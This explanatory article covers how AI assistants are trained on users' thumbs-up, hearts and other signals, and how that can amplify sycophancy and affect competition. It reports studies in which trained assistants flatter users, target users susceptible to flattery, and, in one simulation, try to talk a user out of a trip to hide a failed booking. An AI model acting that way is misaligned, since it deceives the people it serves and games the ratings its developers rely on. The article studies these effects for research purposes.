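# Training AI assistants on their users' feedback: effects on behaviour and on competition

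## How an assistant learns from its users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece, which their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Once an assistant is on the market, its provider can observe whether people click a thumbs-up, reword a question after a poor answer, or come back the next day. Providers use these signals to train the next version and to decide which version to release. The new version then produces new signals, in a cycle called the deployment feedback loop. Critics claim that this loop trains assistants to please users even when this harms them, and that it gives the provider with the most users a lead its rivals cannot buy.

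### From a message to a new model

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model is good at continuing a text but poor at following instructions. Developers correct this before any user gives a rating. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to the same request, people rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without further human help, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers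 use the predicted rating instead.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests for the supervised step, 33,000 for the rankings and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scored the answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Many of the requests came from customers trying out OpenAI's models in a web interface, who saw a notice that their data could be used to train later models. The contractors judged the answers to these customers' requests, whereas with user feedback, users judge the answers to their own requests.

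Suppose a user pastes in a plan to leave her job and open a bakery, and asks the assistant what it thinks. The assistant calls the plan exciting and adds some tips on ovens, and she clicks the thumbs-up.

Under the policy in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, de-linked from the user's ID, and may train on it. The policy covers business customers, whose chats otherwise stay out of training by default. Anthropic applies the same storage rule to its consumer products.

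Many such clicks can be used to train a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Meta assembled a million answers, a tenth of them with a heart, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart from the answer and up to ten turns of conversation. During training, the assistant wrote four answers to a request, a reward model picked the best, and the update made similar answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta gave the heart score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, two scores based on the judgements of paid annotators. Still, if enthusiastic replies to people with bakery plans collect more clicks than sober ones, the heart score will be higher for enthusiastic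 replies and will push the assistant towards writing them.

Training produces a candidate model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that ChatGPT candidates went through at the time: automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, safety evaluations, and hands-on use by experienced staff. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If the results were good, it released the candidate to everyone. Users' feedback on that version goes into the next round of training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

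Other companies run the loop much faster. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in programming assistant, Composer, and ships a new version of the assistant as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. It updates this often because users react to the version they are using, and their reactions become a worse guide to what to change next once that version is replaced. The measured gains per round look modest. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the assistant's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

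### The signals users leave

Explicit signals are deliberate ratings. Implicit signals are things people do for their own reasons, from which the provider infers a rating.

| Signal | Kind | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | The answer was good or bad |
| Heart or other emoji reaction | Explicit | The user liked the answer |
| Choice between two answers side by side | Explicit | The chosen answer was better |
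| Asking for the answer again | Implicit | The first attempt fell short |
| Keeping, changing or deleting suggested text or code | Implicit | What survives was useful |
| Wording of the next message | Implicit | Thanks means success, a correction means failure |
| Length of the conversation | Implicit | The user was interested, or could not get an answer |
| Return the next day | Implicit | The assistant was worth coming back to |

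The literature sometimes classes deliberate feedback as implicit. Han and colleagues, for example, call the heart an implicit signal, but a user has to press and hold a message and then select the heart, which is as deliberate as giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Hearts are also rare, appearing on about one message in a thousand.

Conversations are a richer source of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined 109 real conversations turn by turn and marked where users praised an answer, rephrased their request, pointed out an error (with or without a correction) or asked for clarification. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained such feedback, but little of it was praise. Developers can turn these messages into ordinary training data, as *WildFeedback* (2024) did by extracting 20,281 preference examples from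 conversations with ChatGPT. They can also train directly on the follow-up message, without ratings, using the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), in which follow-ups unrelated to the answer leave the model almost unchanged.

To train an assistant on its users' behaviour, a developer has to choose a rule that turns that behaviour into a score. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the scoring, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises this score therefore makes a suggestion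 only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. Users' keystrokes determine *p*, but Cursor chose the threshold, and a different one would have made Tab suggest edits more or less often given the same keystrokes.

### Users compared with paid annotators

The most obvious difference is price. Lambert puts a small contract for annotator preference data, delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000, and larger buyers spend millions. User feedback comes free with the product. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that user feedback also benefits the provider commercially, since a model that satisfies its users tends to get more use.

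The volume of data differs even more. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, compared with the 33,000 in InstructGPT's ranking data. These counts exaggerate the advantage of keystroke data, because a careful ranking of several full answers contains far more information than one accepted line of code. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, whereas an annotator compares answers to the same request, so standard RLHF does not apply directly and developers need methods that work with unpaired ratings. Users' side-by-side choices inside the product do supply pairs, but nobody checks how carefully users make them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating each user's attentiveness statistically and filtering the data accordingly.

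Annotators and users are both biased, in different directions. Annotators follow written guidelines, so their ratings partly reflect what the guidelines' writers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. Users judge the assistant against their real purposes, which is the best argument for listening to them, but their wishes and blind spots also affect their feedback. Meta's heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to an assistant that has turned them down. Users also often cannot tell whether the assistant did the job. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users appeared to approve of. In customer-service tasks where the customer could not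 see the outcome, 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

For manipulation, the most important difference between annotators and users is how much information the model has about them. An annotator usually has no part in the conversation and no stake in the bakery. The user has just described her plan, her hopes for it and perhaps her mood, and the model produces its answer from that text. Training can therefore favour answers fitted to the particular rater. With user feedback, whoever rates an answer also wrote the request. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, about whether the same person should do both, given the risk of sycophancy.

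### Training, release and memory

Developers can train an assistant on user data or use the data to choose which version to release. The assistant can also remember user data and draw on it in later conversations. A remedy aimed at one of these uses may leave the others unchanged.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it changes the assistant for every user. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models how to apply its behavioural guidelines.

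Even without training on clicks, a developer can let users' behaviour shape an assistant by using it to choose which version to release. Suppose a developer trains five candidates purely on annotators' judgements and ships the one that users return to most. If one candidate flatters more than the others, and flattery brings people back, the developer will ship that one. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95, across ten versions of Meta's model, between the predicted heart score and the change in hearts from live users. They recommend using the score to block releases, but only alongside other checks, because it mainly captures positive tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in April 2025 OpenAI released a candidate that test users liked and came back to more often, despite the doubts of the team responsible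 for ChatGPT's tone. A rule against training on clicks would not stop a company from choosing a release this way, and it would not cover product settings either. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company cut the default time that a ChatGPT model spends reasoning in January 2026 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses.

Memory and personalisation adapt the assistant to one user at a time. The assistant stores facts and preferences from earlier conversations and adds them to the text it works from in later ones, while the weights stay the same. If the bakery owner once asked for encouragement, the assistant may keep encouraging her when she asks about her accounts. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence of a broad increase.

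### The two claims

The first claim is that the loop misaligns the assistant, moving its behaviour away from what serves its users. The mildest form is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. For example, a sycophantic assistant might call the bakery plan exciting even though the rent is higher than the expected sales. Manipulation goes further and influences a user's beliefs, choices or ratings by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool failed, and admitting this would have led to a bad rating. The trained assistant instead tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

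Behaviour drift is a broader term for any change between versions that the developer did not intend. Composer drifted when it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward. Drift can be harmless, and it can come from sources other than users' ratings, so a change in behaviour after an update is weak evidence for the claim unless something links the change to the feedback.

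The other claim, about competition, is that the loop entrenches the provider that already has the most users. A lasting competitive lead based on usage data that rivals cannot obtain is called a data moat. Cursor handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and can see which suggestions programmers accept, while a newcomer without users has no such data. The venture capital firm Greylock states the claim in its strongest form in *RL in Real Life*, predicting that a product that continuously learns from its users becomes "the biggest self-reinforcing product moat". This investor's prediction holds only if more usage data keeps improving the product, users notice the improvement, and rivals have no adequate substitute, such as paid annotators.

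The two claims are in tension. If clicks are a poor guide to quality, collecting a billion more of them should not make an assistant much better, so the leading provider's competitive advantage looks small. That advantage may be large if clicks are a good guide, but then there is less reason to fear what the assistant learns from them. Both claims can be fully true where flattery itself keeps people coming back, because the leading provider would then gain users from the same behaviour that harms them.

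## What user ratings record and what they miss

A thumbs-up records that one user liked something about an answer at the time. The bakery owner clicked hers on the evening she described her plan, before she had signed a lease or sold any bread, so her rating doesn't show whether the answer helped her. The difference between liking an answer and being helped by it matters for both claims about the feedback loop.

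### Who rates, when, and on what evidence

Hearts are rare on Meta AI, which suggests that few users rate anything. Anthropic warns that the people who click its thumbs buttons may not represent Claude's users as a whole. Raters are also more likely to rate conversations that stand out, so the data probably contain too many very good and very bad ones.

Collecting more ratings does not correct for differences in who chooses to rate. If half of all readers like an answer, and they are twice as likely to rate it as the other half, two-thirds of the ratings will be positive, whether the company collects 300 or 300 million. If this skew were the same for every answer, the answers that more readers like would still score higher. Scores become misleading when the skew varies between answers. For example, flattery may score too well because the readers it pleases rate it while the readers it annoys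 scroll on.

Users annoyed by an assistant's flattery can respond without giving a thumbs-down. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, written in the second half of 2025. Some users had learned to skip the compliments, some had written standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and others had moved to a rival assistant. Users who leave also stop giving ratings.

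Users also tend to give ratings early, before they can judge some kinds of advice. They can tell at once whether a recipe is readable, but advice about a lease or a divorce may take months to prove right or wrong. One of the Reddit users believed a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, then lost all motivation after learning that the model praised everybody. Any ratings from the first weeks would presumably have been good. Asking users again later would catch more of these delayed problems.

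When an assistant searches the web, edits files or deals with a booking system, it reports back in a message, and the user rates that message without seeing the work. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the agent for failures because they could not see the outcome. Real users can't see it either unless they open the files or ring the airline.

Finally, many people dislike a refusal or a correction, even a justified one. Meta's heart model learned the dislike of refusals, and there is experimental evidence that people dislike corrections.

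### Agreement and correction

The first detailed evidence that ratings reward agreement came from annotator preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Then they estimated how much each feature counted, using the formula

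P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they do not differ. The weight αᵢ is estimated from people's choices, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so a true answer that contradicted the user's beliefs benefited from being true but was penalized for disagreeing.

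The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they asked crowd-workers without internet access to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that explained the mistake. The workers usually chose the explanation, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Their errors probably arose because they could not tell which answer was true. Hurt pride cannot explain the errors, because the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

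The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the penalty for correcting people seems to come from not explaining the mistake.

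Training on such ratings does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 answers to each request and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. This made the model less likely to change an answer to fit the user's guess, or to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to accept wrong attributions of poems and to adjust its criticism of a text to whether the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

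Those crowd-workers were judging answers to other people's mistakes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines what happens when raters judge answers about their own conduct. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. Another 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models belong to the generation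 of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current ones may score differently.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 804 and 801 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the Reddit forum had blamed their side. They read either an answer approving of their conduct or one matching the forum's judgement. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that gave either approving or critical responses.

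Participants who got approval were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. Making the tone warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling participants whether the answer came from an AI or a human. Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving model more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. A feedback button would have recorded the higher quality rating but not the lower willingness to apologise.

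The critical answers in the comparison disapproved outright, and Cheng and colleagues included no neutral answers, because readers tended to take them as approval. The experiments therefore don't show how much a tactful correction would lower ratings. They also measured what people said they would do after a single exchange, in one country and one language.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but raised questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison depends on whether people treat an assistant as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. Their human answers came from strangers with no stake in the quarrel, and they conceded that people close to the user might answer differently. This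 uncertainty affects the comparison of 11 models with humans much more than the experiments, which compared two kinds of answer.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

The best evidence on ratings given in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's own product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, they measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

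The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a wrong statistic would be mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's.

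Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 such cases. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the user looked for confirmation, got it and built on it. The assistant rarely made things up outright.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 to find out how users felt about the flagged ones. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all the rated conversations. The table compares the flagged conversations with that baseline. Its last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

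| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant on ethics | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
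| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The last column depends partly on how the researchers identified actual harm. For values and actions, the signs of harm often included regret. For example, some people sent a romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say it had been a mistake. Someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it and approving of the conversation, so their ratings didn't reflect harm they hadn't noticed.

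The higher ratings for merely risky conversations are harder to interpret. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The data also pool 14 months in which thumbs-up rates rose and flagged conversations became more common, which would produce some association even if users were indifferent to the risk. These trends can explain only part of a large gap, since the highest monthly thumbs-up rate was 83.7%, four points above the average. The pattern also held within every subject area, so it is not just a result of people rating personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

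The counts are also uncertain. Agreement to within one level of a human's grade doesn't show how often the classifier raises false alarms, and with events this rare, a few false alarms matter. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the reported severe cases of distorted belief. The researchers present their results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who came to regret the advice but never told Claude.

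Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model version, and it built up over several months rather than all at once at the release. A shift towards personal subjects cannot explain all of it, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to rate. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users rate conversations to complain about them, so other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Anthropic adds that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one model generation to the next. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the feedback loop was changing Claude.

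Developers can use a more carefully built reward model instead of raw thumbs ratings, and the same study tested whether this avoids the problem. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite a disempowering reply, such as one in which a user asks for a suspicion to be confirmed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected among them using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If that model penalised disempowerment, choosing the best reply from larger samples should have made disempowering replies rarer. Their rate barely changed in either direction. The reward model did not show the preference for disempowering replies that the thumbs data suggest, but it did not reliably reduce them either. The model that judged the replies for disempowerment sometimes treated near-identical ones differently,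 so the test could have missed a modest effect.

### The paternalism objection and the errors that ratings catch

Users know what they want from an assistant. A developer that overrules their ratings replaces their judgement with its own or its annotators', and it may be wrong about what is good for them.

Some of the replies that counted as disempowering in the Claude study look like good service. In one of the artificial conversations, a tired user with a report due had not eaten by 1 p.m. and asked the assistant to just decide what to do. One reply told the user to stop and eat. The other gave the same advice but added that the user knew best and left the decision to them. The reward model scored the first reply at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, and many tired people would also prefer the first. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an assistant is not harmful in itself, and that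 the high ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the Reddit discussion they studied was positive about flattery and similar behaviour, while 9.5% expressed serious concern. Both figures are rough because they come from counting words on a list. People who defended the behaviour included some who were coping with trauma or isolation, and a mental-health practitioner who thought that ChatGPT's encouragement did real good. The researchers conclude that developers should adjust the amount of affirmation to the situation instead of trying to remove it.

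The objection has less force where people misjudge what they are getting. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the model that agreed with them as objective, fair or honest. They seem to have believed they were getting an impartial opinion, rather than knowingly choosing comfort, and their ratings partly reflect that mistake. Giving weight to a user's own later regret is also hardly paternalistic.

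Training against a user's rating is hardest to justify when the user never comes to regret it. If someone gives Claude a thumbs-up for confirming their conspiracy theory, a developer that trains against that rating is overruling them. The best defence is that these users often ask a factual question, such as whether they are crazy to suspect surveillance, so a false answer doesn't give them what they asked for. This defence doesn't cover questions that aren't factual, such as a tired user asking whether to have lunch.

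Ratings are still useful for catching faults that users dislike and notice before they rate a response, such as crashing code, a misread request or a pointless refusal. They can also help catch flattery when users know the material. One Reddit user gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and noticed that it approved of them all.

How far a developer can trust ratings depends on the subject. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude's conversations, and fewer than 1% of those show moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Programmers often find out within minutes whether their code runs. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure is about 8%, and users have no equivalent way to test the advice. A company could therefore gain a real lead from its users' ratings of code, while ratings of relationship advice, collected in the same way, push its assistant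 towards flattery.

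## How a small bias in ratings becomes a habit of the model

In the annotator data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Training can amplify even a bias this small, so that a six-point gap in ratings turns a model that flatters in one answer out of ten into one that flatters in most answers.

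In an invented example, users ask an assistant about their plans. They give a thumbs-up to 66% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones. Before any training on ratings, 10% of the assistant's answers are flattering.

### From thumbs to a score

When users can only rate an answer as good or bad, a developer can train a reward model to estimate the probability *p* of a good rating:

p(x, y) = σ(r(x, y)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(x, y)))

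Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the answer, and *r* is the reward model's score, which can be any number. The sigmoid function σ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%. Han and colleagues trained Meta's heart model this way.

Solving for the score gives r = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a thumbs-up. A perfectly trained reward model scores flattering answers at ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.663 and candid ones at ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.405, a gap of about 0.26. When people choose between two answers instead, the usual reward model sets the probability that A beats B at σ(r(A) − r(B)). The difference in score is then the log-odds that A beats B, and the rest of the argument is the same.

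### What training does with the score

The developer next trains the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it has seen. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to conversation *x*, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. E[r] is the average score of the trained model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence, so a small β permits large changes.

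This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model, π*, gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal because the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the trained model, π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

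Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a request, it cancels out of the odds, and training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(gap/β). The starting odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 13, which raises the odds to 1.46, so about 59% of answers are flattering. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier to about 174, and about 95% of answers are flattering.

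Meanwhile, the average thumbs-up rate rises from 60.6% to 63.6% in the first case and to 65.7% in the second, which looks like a modest improvement on a chart of user satisfaction.

### Repeated rounds

Suppose the developer cautiously trains at β = 0.1, releases the model and collects new ratings. If the second round starts from the first round's model, it multiplies the odds of flattery by 13 again, and about 95% of answers flatter. Two such rounds have the same effect as one round at half the β, provided the rating gap stays the same and the penalty measures the distance from the latest model. If the developer instead starts from the original model each time, 59% of answers flatter after the second round, as after the first.

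In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens a trait in small language models. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and trained it over several cycles to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. When each cycle continued from the last model, they could reliably make the trait grow, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original, the trait mostly stopped growing. Training a model only to imitate the previous model's answers rarely strengthened a trait. The preference experiments covered four traits, none of them sycophancy, and the simulated preference always favoured the newer model. Real users might tire of an assistant that praises everything, which would shrink the difference between continuing and restarting.

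Developers collect fresh ratings partly to correct a reward model's mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show how this correction can fail in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The developer retrains the reward model on the assistant's answers, so each change in the assistant also changes the next reward model. Standard training ignores this effect. The assistant can then settle on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and the data from those answers can reinforce the error. The proofs assume that the reward model has a single best fit and nearly reaches it between updates. In the paper's small experiments, this collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued.

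### How a new signal weakens an old safeguard

Developers seldom train on user ratings alone. Suppose a second reward, based on annotators' guidelines, scores flattering answers 0.30 lower than candid ones. If the user signal has a share *w* of the total weight and the second reward has the rest, the combined gap is

0.26w − 0.30(1 − w)

This is positive, and training increases flattery, once *w* exceeds about 0.54. The table shows the result of one round at β = 0.1.

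| User signal's share of the weight | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 59% |

The user signal does damage even when its share of the reward is well below the threshold. At a share of 0.3, the assistant flatters less than it did before training, but about five times as often as it would if trained on the second reward alone. The developer has only reduced the second reward's share, not changed the reward itself.

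OpenAI gave an explanation of this kind for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weight given to each reward, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the earlier mix was to a threshold. Even with published weights, such as Meta's, they would also need the spread of each reward's scores, because doubling every score from one reward has the same effect as doubling its weight.

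### Users the model can tell apart

The solution above applies separately to each conversation, and people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Suppose that 20% of users are susceptible to flattery and give a thumbs-up to 90% of flattering answers but only 50% of candid ones. The other users slightly prefer candour, and give a thumbs-up to 62.5% of candid answers and 60% of flattering ones. The averages over all users are still 66% for flattering answers and 60% for candid ones.

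If the reward model and the assistant cannot distinguish these groups, training at β = 0.1 leads to 59% flattery for everybody, as before. If they can, the assistant learns to flatter susceptible users almost every time and the others less than 4% of the time. Treating the groups differently earns it an average thumbs-up rate of 68%, higher than the 66% it would get by flattering everyone.

The trained model also looks better on a test of average behaviour, because only 23% of all its answers are now flattering. If susceptible users made up 2% of the total, with the same tastes, the overall rate would be under 6%, lower than before training, even though the model would flatter nearly every susceptible user. A developer who tracked the average would conclude that training had reduced the problem. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to target susceptible users even at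 this 2% share. To detect such targeting, testers have to include prompts with the cues that susceptible users give, and report the results for those prompts separately.

### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Real answers do not come in two kinds with fixed scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition that covers the general case. They consider requests in which the user signals a false belief, and set *A* to 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. In the notation used here, training changes the probability of an endorsing answer by

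Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z(x)

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy grows if endorsing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting ones. The starting model also matters. If only one answer in a thousand flattered at the outset, the first round in the bakery example would raise flattery to just 1.3%.

When β is large and training changes the model only slightly, the average scores of flattering and candid answers determine which kind becomes more common. With stronger training, a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 flattering answers each get a thumbs-up 58% of the time, and the hundredth is charming enough to get one 80% of the time. Flattery's average is then still below candour's 60%, yet the exact solution at β = 0.1 flatters about 95% of the time, almost always with the charming answer.

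Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores to people's comparisons of endorsing and correcting answers. The gap depends on the average log-odds that the endorsing answer wins, so endorsing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average if people strongly prefer a few of the corrections. For example, if endorsing answers win 55% of the time against nine kinds of correction and 10% of the time against a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, and weak training reduces sycophancy.

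To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each request and scored them with publicly available models. Endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of requests. On those requests, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common as the number of answers grew, while on the rest it made sycophancy less common. This could help explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall under optimisation.

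The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and neither holds in practice. It also takes people's bias as given. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a different formal account, largely does too. It derives sycophancy from feedback that rewards agreement, combined with a learner whose model of human preferences is too simple. Neither account establishes how large the bias is among an assistant's users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is greatest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, as with user feedback, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to mistake agreement for accuracy.

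Training can amplify a trait even if people don't like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that answered requests containing the words "can you" with either a good answer mentioning "AI" or a poor answer without the term. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, preferred the good answers. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, yet preference training raised the share of answers with the term from 19% to 100%. The amplification disappeared when the researchers made both kinds of answer equally good. They had created this link between quality and bias deliberately, but similar links could arise by accident. If an assistant's most flattering answers are also its most thorough, users who reward thoroughness will strengthen the flattery as well.

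### Choosing a release is also optimisation

Releasing the candidate model that gets the most thumbs-up in an A/B test selects among models in the same way that picking the highest-scoring of several responses selects among answers. If the next candidates are variations on the winner, each round of selection can build on the last.

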